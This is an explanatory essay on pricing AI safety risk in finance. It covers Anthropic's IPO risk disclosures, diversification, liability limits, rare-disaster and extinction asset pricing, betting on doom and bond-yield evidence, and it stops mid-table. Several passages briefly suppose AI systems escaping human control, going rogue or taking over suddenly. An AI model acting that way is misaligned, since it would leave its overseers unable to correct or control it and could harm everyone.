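# How AI safety enters financial risk assessment

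## Which AI risks an investor has to assess, and who bears the loss

AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Financial risk assessment means estimating how much an asset, a company or a bank could lose, how likely that loss is, and what an investor should pay given that risk. The two fields overlap because pension funds, insurers and banks now own shares and bonds whose value depends on how AI systems behave.

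In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Buyers paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). At that price the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic told these buyers in its prospectus, the document with which a company first offers its shares, that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

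A company can raise a record sum while warning that its technology might end the market in which its shares trade. The buyers may think the danger is remote. They may also take it seriously and pay much the same, because no other investment would serve them better in a world without markets. And they may give little weight to a lesser disaster, because much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares. We can't tell from the price alone which of these explanations apply.

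### Three levels of harm

People use "AI risk" for events of very different sizes, and an assessment that mixes them goes wrong early. The smallest kind hurts one company. In 2019 the driver of a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system, bent down to look for a dropped phone and ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. A jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). No other carmaker had to pay, but an analyst who had estimated only the harm would have badly underestimated Tesla's cost, because punitive damages made up more than four fifths of the total.

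Harm to the financial system requires a weakness that many institutions share. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to find a flaw in software that most large banks run, and breaks into twenty of them before anyone has written a patch. The banks halt payments to contain the damage, so a company expecting money that morning cannot pay its suppliers. A fund that needs cash sells bonds at whatever price it can get, which lowers bond prices and causes losses for bondholders who were not attacked.

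*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), identifies this effect of scale, rather than any new type of attack, as the main danger. It cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders now need 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they enter into the rest of a network. It also describes two payment failures that spilled into core markets, one in the euro area's TARGET system in February 2025 and one at the Bank of England in 2023. Neither involved an AI attacker, so they are good evidence that payment failures spread but don't show how often AI will cause them. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) named two buffers: few people had access to the most capable models, and attackers found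 specialised financial software harder to target than open-source code. The IMF expected both to erode quickly.

The largest level is catastrophe for society. Someone might use an AI model to design a pathogen and start a pandemic that kills millions. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. AI systems acting on their own at large scale could also cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. Catastrophic AI risk covers all such disasters, and existential risk is the subset in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The distinction matters financially because a terrible pandemic would leave survivors who own assets and badly need money, while extinction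 would leave no one.

### Why only some risks earn a premium

How much an investor should charge for bearing a harm depends on both its size and whether the investor can diversify it away.

Diversification reduces firm-specific risk, such as a lawsuit against one company, but does not remove systematic risk, which moves most assets together. If 100 companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing half their value in a lawsuit this year, an investor who holds only one of them loses 1% on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 7%. Spreading the money equally over all 100 leaves the average loss at 1% but cuts the standard deviation to 0.7%, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of holdings. If the 2% chance is instead of a single event that halves the value of all the companies at once, the average loss is still 1%, but the standard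 deviation stays at 7% however many of them the investor holds.

Only the systematic risk should earn a risk premium, which is the extra expected return that investors demand for holding an asset that does badly in bad times. If a buyer who owns a single stock wants an extra 3% a year for the lawsuit risk, a fund that owns all 100 companies can offer a higher price, because that risk barely affects its total return. No fund can outbid other buyers this way when the risk is the common event, because owning more companies doesn't spread it away. The average loss of 1% lowers the price in both cases, separately from any premium.

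The argument holds only if buyers are well diversified and companies are small. Founders and employees of AI companies, however, often have most of their wealth in a single stock. A company valued at more than a trillion dollars can also be a noticeable part of an index fund. If it makes up 4% of the fund and loses half its value, the fund loses 2%.

Lawsuits are also not always independent. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over two days in October 2026. State attorneys general brought eight of them, and many of the allegations echoed claims that the social media company Meta had recently settled. If a legal argument wins against one chatbot maker, plaintiffs can use it against the others. Some risk that looks specific to one firm is therefore common to the industry, and an investor can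 dilute it only by owning enough companies outside AI.

Systemic risk, as distinct from systematic risk, is the risk that a failure spreads through banks, markets or shared infrastructure and disrupts the financial system. A rise in interest rates can lower the prices of most shares and bonds without causing any bank to fail, so it is systematic but not systemic. A payment failure can spread from bank to bank but barely affect the year's returns if engineers repair it by evening. A severe AI-driven attack on finance would probably be both systematic and systemic. Portfolio managers care mainly about the common fall in prices, while central banks care mainly about the spread of the failure.

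### From risk to price

An asset's expected cash flow is the average of the payments it might make, weighted by their probabilities. The discount rate is the yearly return an investor uses to convert that average into a price today, and it is higher for riskier payments. At a rate of 10%, a payment of 110 due in a year is worth 100 now.

The stochastic discount factor is a finer tool. It replaces the single rate with a separate weight for a dollar in each possible future, high when investors are poor and low when they are rich (and zero if nobody is left to spend it, which is why extinction needs separate treatment). The price is then the sum, over all futures, of probability × discount factor × payment. Suppose next year is good with a probability of 90% and a discount factor of 0.9, or bad with a probability of 10% and a discount factor of 1.5:

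- A bond pays 90 in either case, and its price is 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 90 = 86.40.
- A share pays 100 in the good year and nothing in the bad one, and its price is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81.

The share and the bond both have an expected cash flow of 90, but the share is cheaper because it fails exactly when investors most need the money. Its implied discount rate is about 11.1%, against 4.2% for the bond, so the risk premium is about 7 percentage points. If the share instead failed at random, with the same 10% chance in good years and bad, its price would rise to 86.40, the same as the bond's, and the premium would disappear, consistent with the earlier diversification argument.

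The expected cost of an AI-related lawsuit unrelated to the state of the economy belongs in the cash flow forecast. The risk of an AI shock that would strike in bad times, or cause them, lowers the expected cash flow and also raises the discount rate. A common mistake is to deduct the lawsuit from the forecast and then add a percentage point or two to the discount rate "for AI risk", which counts the lawsuit twice.

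To find out what investors believe about such risks, researchers often use an event study, which tests whether prices moved more than usual around the date of some news. They first estimate from past trading how a share normally moves with the market. If it tends to move 1.2% for every 1% in the market, and the market falls 1% on the day of an AI incident, the expected return is −1.2%. If the share falls 4%, the abnormal return (the actual return minus the expected return) is −2.8%. Whether that suggests a reaction to the incident depends on how much the share price varies on ordinary days. Because the method subtracts the market's movement, it misses any effect that the news had on all companies alike. News that made investors fear a general catastrophe could therefore leave almost no abnormal returns.

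Anthropic's shares jumped 17% after listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), but this doesn't show how buyers judged the warnings in its prospectus. An event study compares a share's return with its normal return, and a new share has no trading history from which to estimate one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had also been public for more than three weeks, and new shares often jump on their first day, whatever their prospectuses contain.

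### When the damage exceeds what the firm is worth

Even a perfectly informed share price leaves out part of the harm. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a firm worth 100, with no debt or insurance, sells a product that causes a loss of 1,000. The victims sue and win, and the firm hands over everything it has. Shareholders lose 100, and the victims bear the other 900, or taxpayers do if the government compensates them. The firm's market value would have fallen by the same 100 if the damage had been 200 or a million.

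This distorts decisions before any accident happens. If the accident has a 1% chance in a given year, the expected harm is 10 and the shareholders' expected loss is 1. A safety measure that costs 3 and removes the danger would leave society 7 better off and the shareholders 2 worse off. A board that looks only at the share price will reject it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because the firm has too little money to pay a court judgment for the full loss.

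If anything, the example overstates how much victims would recover. Much of a fast-growing AI company's value is profit that investors expect in later years, and a disaster may wipe that out before anyone can claim it. If the firm has borrowed, its lenders compete with the victims for what remains, so bondholders bear some of the loss too. Insurance may not cover the shortfall. In the filing that Nolan describes, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

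The missing 900 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Benefits can spill over too. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant and so protects the neighbours, who pay nothing for it. Homeowners therefore spend too little on fire safety. AI harms that fall short of catastrophe can also go uncompensated. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic covered the risks AI poses to its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti's own register lists 103 AI harms, including people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Criticising a prospectus for this omission is a little unfair, since a prospectus exists to inform buyers. But harms to others still matter to investors,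 because shareholders may bear the losses later if courts or legislators make companies pay for them.

Some shareholders lose more from an accident than the firm's share price reflects. A diversified owner, such as a pension or index fund, owns shares in nearly every large company. Suppose a fund owns 1% of each, and 600 of the uncompensated 900 falls on other listed companies. The fund loses 1 through the firm that caused the accident and 6 through the rest of its portfolio. With a 1% chance of the accident, the safety measure saves the fund 0.07 a year and costs it 0.03. The fund should therefore want the measure, but an investor who owns only that firm should not.

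A company's legal form can shift this balance a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows the board to pay for the safety measure, but it doesn't increase the money available to compensate victims.

### How safety reaches an asset's value

Asked what AI models going rogue would mean for Anthropic's investors, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, listed legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers, in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Rolfes also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products, so safety can cost money as well as save it. With lenders, insurers and the wider economy added, the main channels are these:

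- Liability: courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, up to what it owns.
- Regulation: an incident at any one laboratory could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry, as Anthropic warned in the filing that Ortutay describes.
- Customers: businesses put off buying, or demand stronger contracts, when they doubt that a product is safe.
- Financing: lenders charge more after an incident, and a missed obligation can trigger defaults on other contracts, a danger in Anthropic's filing that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights.
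- Insurance: cover can disappear, and US state regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).
- Survival of the economy: after a large enough catastrophe there are no customers, courts or markets through which any asset could pay.

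## Valuing assets when a catastrophe could destroy the market itself

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the rule for pricing an asset compactly:

price = E[M × payoff]

Here E is the probability-weighted average over all futures, and M is the stochastic discount factor. A catastrophe can destroy the payoff, as a bankruptcy does, but it can also raise M or reduce it to zero.

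### A dollar after a disaster and a dollar after extinction

In the standard model, M depends on how much people can consume. If consumption falls to a fraction B of its normal level, a dollar counts B^−γ times as much as usual. The exponent γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike swings in their living standards. Economists usually put γ between about 2 and 5.

Suppose an AI disaster would cut consumption by 40%, and the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is 4. A dollar received in the disaster is then worth 0.6^−4, or about 7.7, times as much as a dollar in normal times. If the disaster has a probability of 1%, a claim that pays $100 when it happens has an expected payment of $1 but is worth 0.01 × 7.7 × $100, or about $7.70, before discounting for time.

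In extinction M is zero, because nobody is left to spend the money. A claim that pays $100 after extinction is therefore worth nothing today, even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming. The formula describes people who have become poor, so it does not apply to extinction. Treating extinction as a 100% fall in consumption would give 0^−4, which is infinite, and make the claim look infinitely valuable.

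Finance theory normally rules out M = 0 because it would let an investor get a chance of a payment for free. Andrews and Farboodi argue that AI may be an exception. M could also be zero, they say, at the opposite extreme, in a post-scarcity economy where everyone has all they could want.

The table applies the rule to four assets, ignoring time discounting. The first three pay 100 next year if nothing goes wrong.

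| Asset | No catastrophe possible | 1% chance of the survivable disaster | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond, pays 100 even in the disaster | 100 | 106.7 | 99 |
| Share that pays 80 in the disaster | 100 | 105.2 | 99 |
| Share that pays 20 in the disaster | 100 | 100.5 | 99 |
| Claim that pays 100 only in the catastrophe | 0 | 7.7 | 0 |

The risk of extinction lowers the prices of the bond and both shares by 1%, so their relative prices stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors believe about futures in which M is above zero. An analyst therefore can't infer the probability of extinction by comparing the price of a risky share with that of a safe one.

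The survivable disaster makes the assets' prices differ. The share that pays only 20 in that disaster is about 6% cheaper than the bond, because it pays little when people most need the money. It still costs slightly more than it would if no disaster were possible, because people who fear a disaster want to save more, and their saving raises the price of almost everything that might still pay afterwards.

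*Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro, 2005) draws the same distinction for shares that pay dividends indefinitely. In its model, a permanent 1% yearly chance that the world ends raises the returns on shares and on safe assets by one percentage point each, for as long as the world lasts, so the gap between them, the equity premium, does not change. The price-earnings ratio falls from 24.7 to 19.6, a much larger drop than the 1% in the table, because the danger returns every year and makes earnings less likely to arrive the further off they are.

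### What past disasters say about the survivable case

To explain an older puzzle about share returns, economists modelled disasters that markets survive. Shares in the G7 countries have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills, while a standard model without disasters predicts a gap of less than 0.2 points. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) developed Rietz's earlier suggestion that fear of rare collapses could explain the difference. Barro counted 60 falls of at least 15% in output per person across 35 countries over a century, which implies a 1.7% chance a year for each country. The largest fall was 64%, and most came with the world wars or the Great Depression.

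With these disasters in the model and a risk aversion of 4, the predicted premium rises to 3.6 points, or 5.4 once companies carry a normal amount of debt. At a risk aversion of 3, the figures are 1.6 and 2.4. The value of an AI disaster claim is also sensitive to risk aversion. The claim worth $7.70 above would be worth about $4.60 at a risk aversion of 3. There is also no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate their probability or size.

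Government bills have also been an unreliable safe asset in past disasters. During the Great Depression, shares lost about 15% a year after inflation, while bills gained 7.5%. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year in the countries with data, and bills lost 18%, mainly because of inflation. Bills may therefore protect an investor in an AI disaster that resembles a depression but not in one that resembles a war. Barro suggested gold, diamonds and perhaps human capital (people's skills) as better stores of value in wartime, but skills are a poor hedge against AI if AI makes them worthless.

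*Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix, 2012) gives each asset its own recovery rate, the fraction of its dividend that survives the disaster. The two shares in the table differ in this rate. The model also helps to explain why options that pay only after a very large fall in the market cost more than the standard Black–Scholes formula predicts, because these options pay when M is high.

In the simple model, asset prices tend to rise with the probability of disaster, which Gabaix regards as an anomaly. To study changes in that probability, he recommends a more complex version with Epstein–Zin preferences, in which people's dislike of risk no longer dictates how much they save. The 7.7 in the example is therefore more reliable for comparing the values of assets than for predicting how the whole market would move.

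### Why people who fear extinction may not short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly challenged people who fear AI to bet on their fears. Most recently, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he answers the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Chivers concludes that betting against the market would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replies that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm when investors could collect on their bets, well before everyone dies.

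Chivers is right about sudden extinction. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance of sudden extinction over the next ten years and an 80% chance that share prices double. A $100 short position loses $100 if prices double. In extinction, the share becomes worthless and the short seller is $100 ahead on paper, but M is zero, so the gain has no value. Raising the probability of extinction to 90% makes the loss less likely but still produces no usable gain.

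A short seller who expects a crash has to be able to keep the position open until it comes. Say the investor puts up $50 to short $100 of shares, and the broker requires the investor's own money to stay above 30% of the shares' current value. Once the shares reach $116, the investor has $34 left and needs almost $35, so the broker demands more cash (a margin call) or closes the position. If the shares reach $150, the investor's whole $50 is gone, and without more cash the investor can't keep the position open to profit from a crash the following year.

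This trade would have lost heavily in recent markets. AI-linked companies gained $27 trillion in value over three years, according to a news article quoted in NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment* (2026). Prices also swing violently. Cowen notes in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July.

Cowen proposes spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, and choosing ones that pay only if the market falls very far. This avoids margin calls because the buyer can lose no more than the purchase price. Whether it is worth doing depends on how many catastrophes would come with warning.

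Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put pays 10 if the index crashes to 50. If other investors see a 0.5% chance of that crash and value a dollar in the crash at 7.7 times its normal worth, the put costs 0.005 × 7.7 × 10, or about 0.39. Using the same weight, a believer who sees a 2% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would value the put at 1.54 if every such catastrophe began with the crash and left time to spend the payout. If only a quarter of them did, the put would be worth about 0.39 to the believer, the same as its price. Below a quarter, AI risk alone would not justify buying it.

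People who expect a sudden takeover by AI and people who expect years of worsening accidents can therefore disagree about the put's value even if they assign the same probability to doom. The LessWrong essay *You can't really bet on doom* grants that a gradual catastrophe would probably hurt the AI laboratories, so a short seller could enjoy a few months of gains before everything else failed. Those gains would be worth something, though less than the same money would be to someone with a normal life ahead.

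Many people worried about AI have made the opposite bet. Matthew Yglesias, replying to Cowen in the newsletter Slow Boring, says their investment advice has been mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia or options that pay if the market soars. This fits their beliefs if they expect AI to be hugely profitable until it becomes uncontrollable. Cowen discounts such holdings as "easy bets", since someone who is wrong about AI still earns a normal return on shares. He is right that a long position proves little. But he also infers from their not buying puts that they don't, deep down, expect things to go so badly, and this doesn't follow for anyone whose main fear is extinction without warning.

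Someone who fears such a catastrophe can do better than shorting by spending money now that they might not live to spend later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who think markets are wrong about AI can borrow cheaply today. At a 4% interest rate after inflation, $1 borrowed for a year costs $1.04 to repay. A borrower who sees a 3% chance that the world ends first expects to repay 0.97 × $1.04, or about $1.01. Spending savings earlier works for the same reason and needs no lender. If enough people did either, interest rates would rise, so researchers look for evidence of these beliefs in bond yields.

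Borrowing becomes dangerous if the catastrophe is survivable. Someone who has spent their savings and then loses a job to AI still owes the debt, when each dollar matters more to them. In Barro's model, people save less when the world is more likely to end, but save more when a survivable disaster is more likely. Most people who worry about AI fear both, so a large loan is a good idea only for those who think extinction is much more likely than a survivable disaster.

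Much of Cowen's challenge therefore still applies to disasters that most people would survive. Someone who expects AI to enable a terrible pandemic or a long banking shutdown can't reply that winnings would be worthless, because they would arrive when M is high. That person could still object that protection is expensive or that the option's seller may not be able to pay.

Barro observed that a general loss of property rights affects prices just as the end of the world does, because all claims pay nothing in either case. But while no contract could help after extinction, the survivors of a default would badly want a claim that still paid, such as gold in their own possession or an insurance policy backed by money set aside in advance.

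### AI shares as insurance against being made poorer by AI

A survivable AI shock need not lower AI share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a shock that makes the economy richer but most investors poorer, so AI shares rise when their owners need the money. For example, if AI halved an accountant's income, shares in the company that sells the software would help offset the loss.

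AI agents generated most of this paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, specified the model and designed the tests that the agents' drafts had to pass, then corrected a few errors by hand.

The model has two groups. A typical household buys and sells public shares, and its willingness to pay sets their prices. AI owners hold private capital that the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet. Each year, a "singularity", meaning a sudden jump in AI productivity, happens with probability p. In Chen's calibration, total consumption then rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it did before. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75^−4, or about 3.2, times as much to the household as before.

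Public AI companies start with 15% of all dividends. After the singularity, they receive 32% of a total that is 50% larger, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other companies rise to only 1.2 times. The household pays extra for AI shares today because they pay much more after it has become poorer. The shares are only partial insurance, because most of the gains go to private capital. If the household could buy that capital too, it could hedge fully, and most of the premium on AI shares would disappear.

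Chen then adds extinction, as a fraction ξ of singularities. The model assumes that the economy normally grows by 2% a year and that people value each year 4% less than the one before. It gives these price-dividend ratios, meaning the share price divided by the yearly dividend:

| Yearly probability of a singularity (p) | AI shares, ξ = 0% | Other shares, ξ = 0% | Ratio of the two | AI shares, ξ = 20% | Other shares, ξ = 20% | Ratio of the two |
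|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of occurring each year and carries no extinction risk, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, they pay 1.7 times as much.

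The premium on AI shares narrows because Chen holds p fixed, so each extra chance of extinction replaces a chance of the survivable singularity in which AI shares pay off. It does not narrow because investors dump AI shares for fear that AI might kill them. In the table, p at 0.8% with no extinction risk and p at 1% with ξ at 20% both give a 0.8% yearly chance of a survivable singularity, but the second case adds a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction. That lowers AI shares from 21.2 to 20.5 and other shares from 12.3 to 12.0, and the ratio stays at 1.7. As in Barro's model, adding extinction risk while keeping the other risks the same lowers both kinds of share by similar proportions.

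These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the actual market. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth explains part of that, and the S&P 500 also contains many companies that depend on AI. The results also depend heavily on the size of the shock. When Chen tries a singularity that multiplies output tenfold and halves the household's consumption, AI shares have no finite price unless the government transfers some of the gains to the household.

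The paper has two technical problems that matter to anyone reusing it. Its shortcut formula assumes that the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is the same after a singularity as before. The formula is very inaccurate at these parameters, so the figures above come from Chen's exact calculation. Proposition 3 states that households who can't hedge may block AI development even when its total benefits exceed its costs. Chen reports in the preface that this holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk, an error that the AI agents checking the paper missed.

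### Errors to look for in a valuation

A single probability for "AI catastrophe" isn't enough to predict even whether prices should rise or fall. In Barro's 2005 calibration, where a survivable disaster halves output, raising the yearly probability of disaster by one percentage point lowers the safe interest rate by about seven points, while raising the yearly probability of extinction by one point raises the rate by one point. If both risks increase, the safe rate falls unless extinction risk grows more than about seven times as much as disaster risk. Price-earnings ratios rise unless extinction risk grows more than about three times as much. A usable assessment has to state the two probabilities separately and state whether contracts would still pay in the survivable case.

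AI share prices can also be high when investors fear AI. In Chen's model without extinction, raising p from 0.1% to 1% increases the price-dividend ratio of AI shares from 10.4 to 26.5. An observer might take the increase as a sign of confidence, although investors now think AI is ten times as likely to make them poorer. Fear of extinction does lower prices, but in Barro's model a 1% yearly risk lowers the price-earnings ratio by only about a fifth, which optimism about profits could easily offset.

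## Inferring beliefs about AI from interest rates

People who fear that AI will cause human extinction, or expect it to make them several times richer, have reason to save less and borrow more. If many investors held either belief, interest rates would rise. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore propose watching real yields, the annual returns on bonds after inflation, for signs of these beliefs. They prefer bond yields to share prices as an indicator because faster growth could move share prices either way, by raising both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

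Yields rise whether investors expect powerful AI to go well or to be catastrophic. This helps a forecaster who only wants to know when powerful AI will arrive, but someone assessing catastrophic risk cannot tell from a high yield which outcome investors expect.

### The formula and its evidence

In the simplest version of the theory, the real yield on a safe bond is

r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

- r is the real yield per year.
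- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people value consumption less just because it comes later.
- δ is the hazard rate of extinction, meaning its probability per year given that it has not happened yet.
- γ is relative risk aversion. In this formula it also measures how much people want their consumption to be steady over time.
- μ is the expected yearly growth of consumption (strictly, of its logarithm).
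- σ is the standard deviation of that growth.

The formula follows from the previous section's pricing rule, under which a bond that pays 1 next year costs the expected stochastic discount factor. This price is the product of two factors. Impatience and the chance of extinction contribute e^(−ρ−δ), since a dollar is worth nothing after extinction. Growth contributes e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²), if its logarithm is normally distributed. The yield is minus the logarithm of the price.

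Chow and colleagues give an example in which ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real yield of 2%, while growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, implies 31%.

The last term instead lowers the yield, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. At a γ of 2, a standard deviation of 2% lowers the yield by only 0.08 percentage points, but one of 10% lowers it by 2 points. Investors can therefore expect much faster growth without the yield rising much. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy with substantial risk and expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, in which the safe rate rises by only about half a point.

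Growth also has to make an extra dollar less valuable to raise yields. That might not happen if people care only about keeping up with their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. Chow and colleagues note that the risk of extinction would still raise yields in both cases.

To test the link with growth, they used professional forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years. They measured ten-year real yields with inflation-linked bonds, or by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and removed an estimate of default risk. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real yields rose by 0.2 to 1 point across the regressions, with an average of 0.53. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in these yield changes. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper also finds that medium-term real rates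 rise with expected growth.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The slope of 0.53 is an estimate of γ in the formula, and it is well below the 2 to 5 that economists usually assume. With that slope, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to yields instead of 29. Even that figure extrapolates far beyond the data, since Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys.

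The paper has no comparable data on extinction, so it relies on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies confirm that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that a danger shared by everyone moves a country's interest rates.

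### From a probability of doom to a yield

A probability of doom implies a specific effect on yields only if it covers a stated period. Suppose an investor takes the lower end of Dario Amodei's range, 10%, and applies it to the next ten years. The chance of survival is then 90%, so a constant annual hazard rate δ must satisfy e^(−10δ) = 0.9, which gives δ = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. If the marginal buyer (the investor whose willingness to pay sets the price) believed this, ten-year real yields would be about 1.05 percentage points higher.

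A rise in yields of one percentage point greatly reduces the price of a long bond. With continuous compounding, a 30-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end, costs 54.9 per 100 of face value at a yield of 2%. At 3% it costs 40.7, about a quarter less.

The table starts from a real yield of 2% at both maturities. The 30-year yield rises by the full 1.05 points only if the danger lasts 30 years. If the danger ends after 10 years, because people have either solved the problem or been killed by it, the bond's price falls by 10% and its yield rises by only 0.35 points, to 2.35%.

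| Chance of extinction within ten years | Hazard rate per year | Ten-year real yield | 30-year real yield if the danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 2.51% | 2.17% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 3.05% | 2.35% |
| 25% | 2.88% | 4.88% | 2.96% |
| 50% | 6.93% | 8.93% | 4.31% |

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real yield in the United States was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He concluded that markets were not confidently predicting growth anywhere near 30% in the next couple of decades. A rise to 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

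A modest fear of extinction is just as hard to detect. With the assumptions that gave 2% above, a yield of 2.75% leaves 0.75 percentage points unexplained. If that gap were a hazard rate, it would imply a 7% chance of extinction per decade. But if γ is 2 and expected growth is 1.5%, the formula predicts 4% without any extinction risk, and the hazard rate would have to be negative to match a 2.75% yield. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, so we can't tell from the level of yields whether investors see a risk of this size.

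Heavy investment in AI can raise yields even if nobody expects explosive growth or extinction, so the recent rise in yields does not show that investors expect either. A Reuters columnist describes a growing consensus that AI is pushing up the neutral rate, the real interest rate at which the economy is in balance, partly because companies are borrowing and investing so much. The column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will push rates up or down. Federal Reserve Governor Barr has raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity, while Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

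### How yields moved when laboratories released new models

Researchers use event studies to try to separate AI's effect on yields from other influences. Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If these releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen.

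US Treasury yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline exceeded 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields were still lower about six weeks after a release. Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, fell too. The declines typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

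More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. For instance, 12 August 2025 was five trading days after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and three after the release of GPT-5. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that estimates a typical effect for each number of days before or after a release, and treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects from all nearby releases. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change over the window around a release.

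Andrews and Farboodi then checked whether chance could explain the falls. For a permutation test, they drew random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often these dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random, which fails if one laboratory rushes out a model in response to another's. A time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole yield series forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave similarly throughout the period, and it requires so much later data that they had to drop releases after 7 July 2025.

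The paper also splits the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which suggests good news about the pace of progress, and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities at once. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect.

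| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
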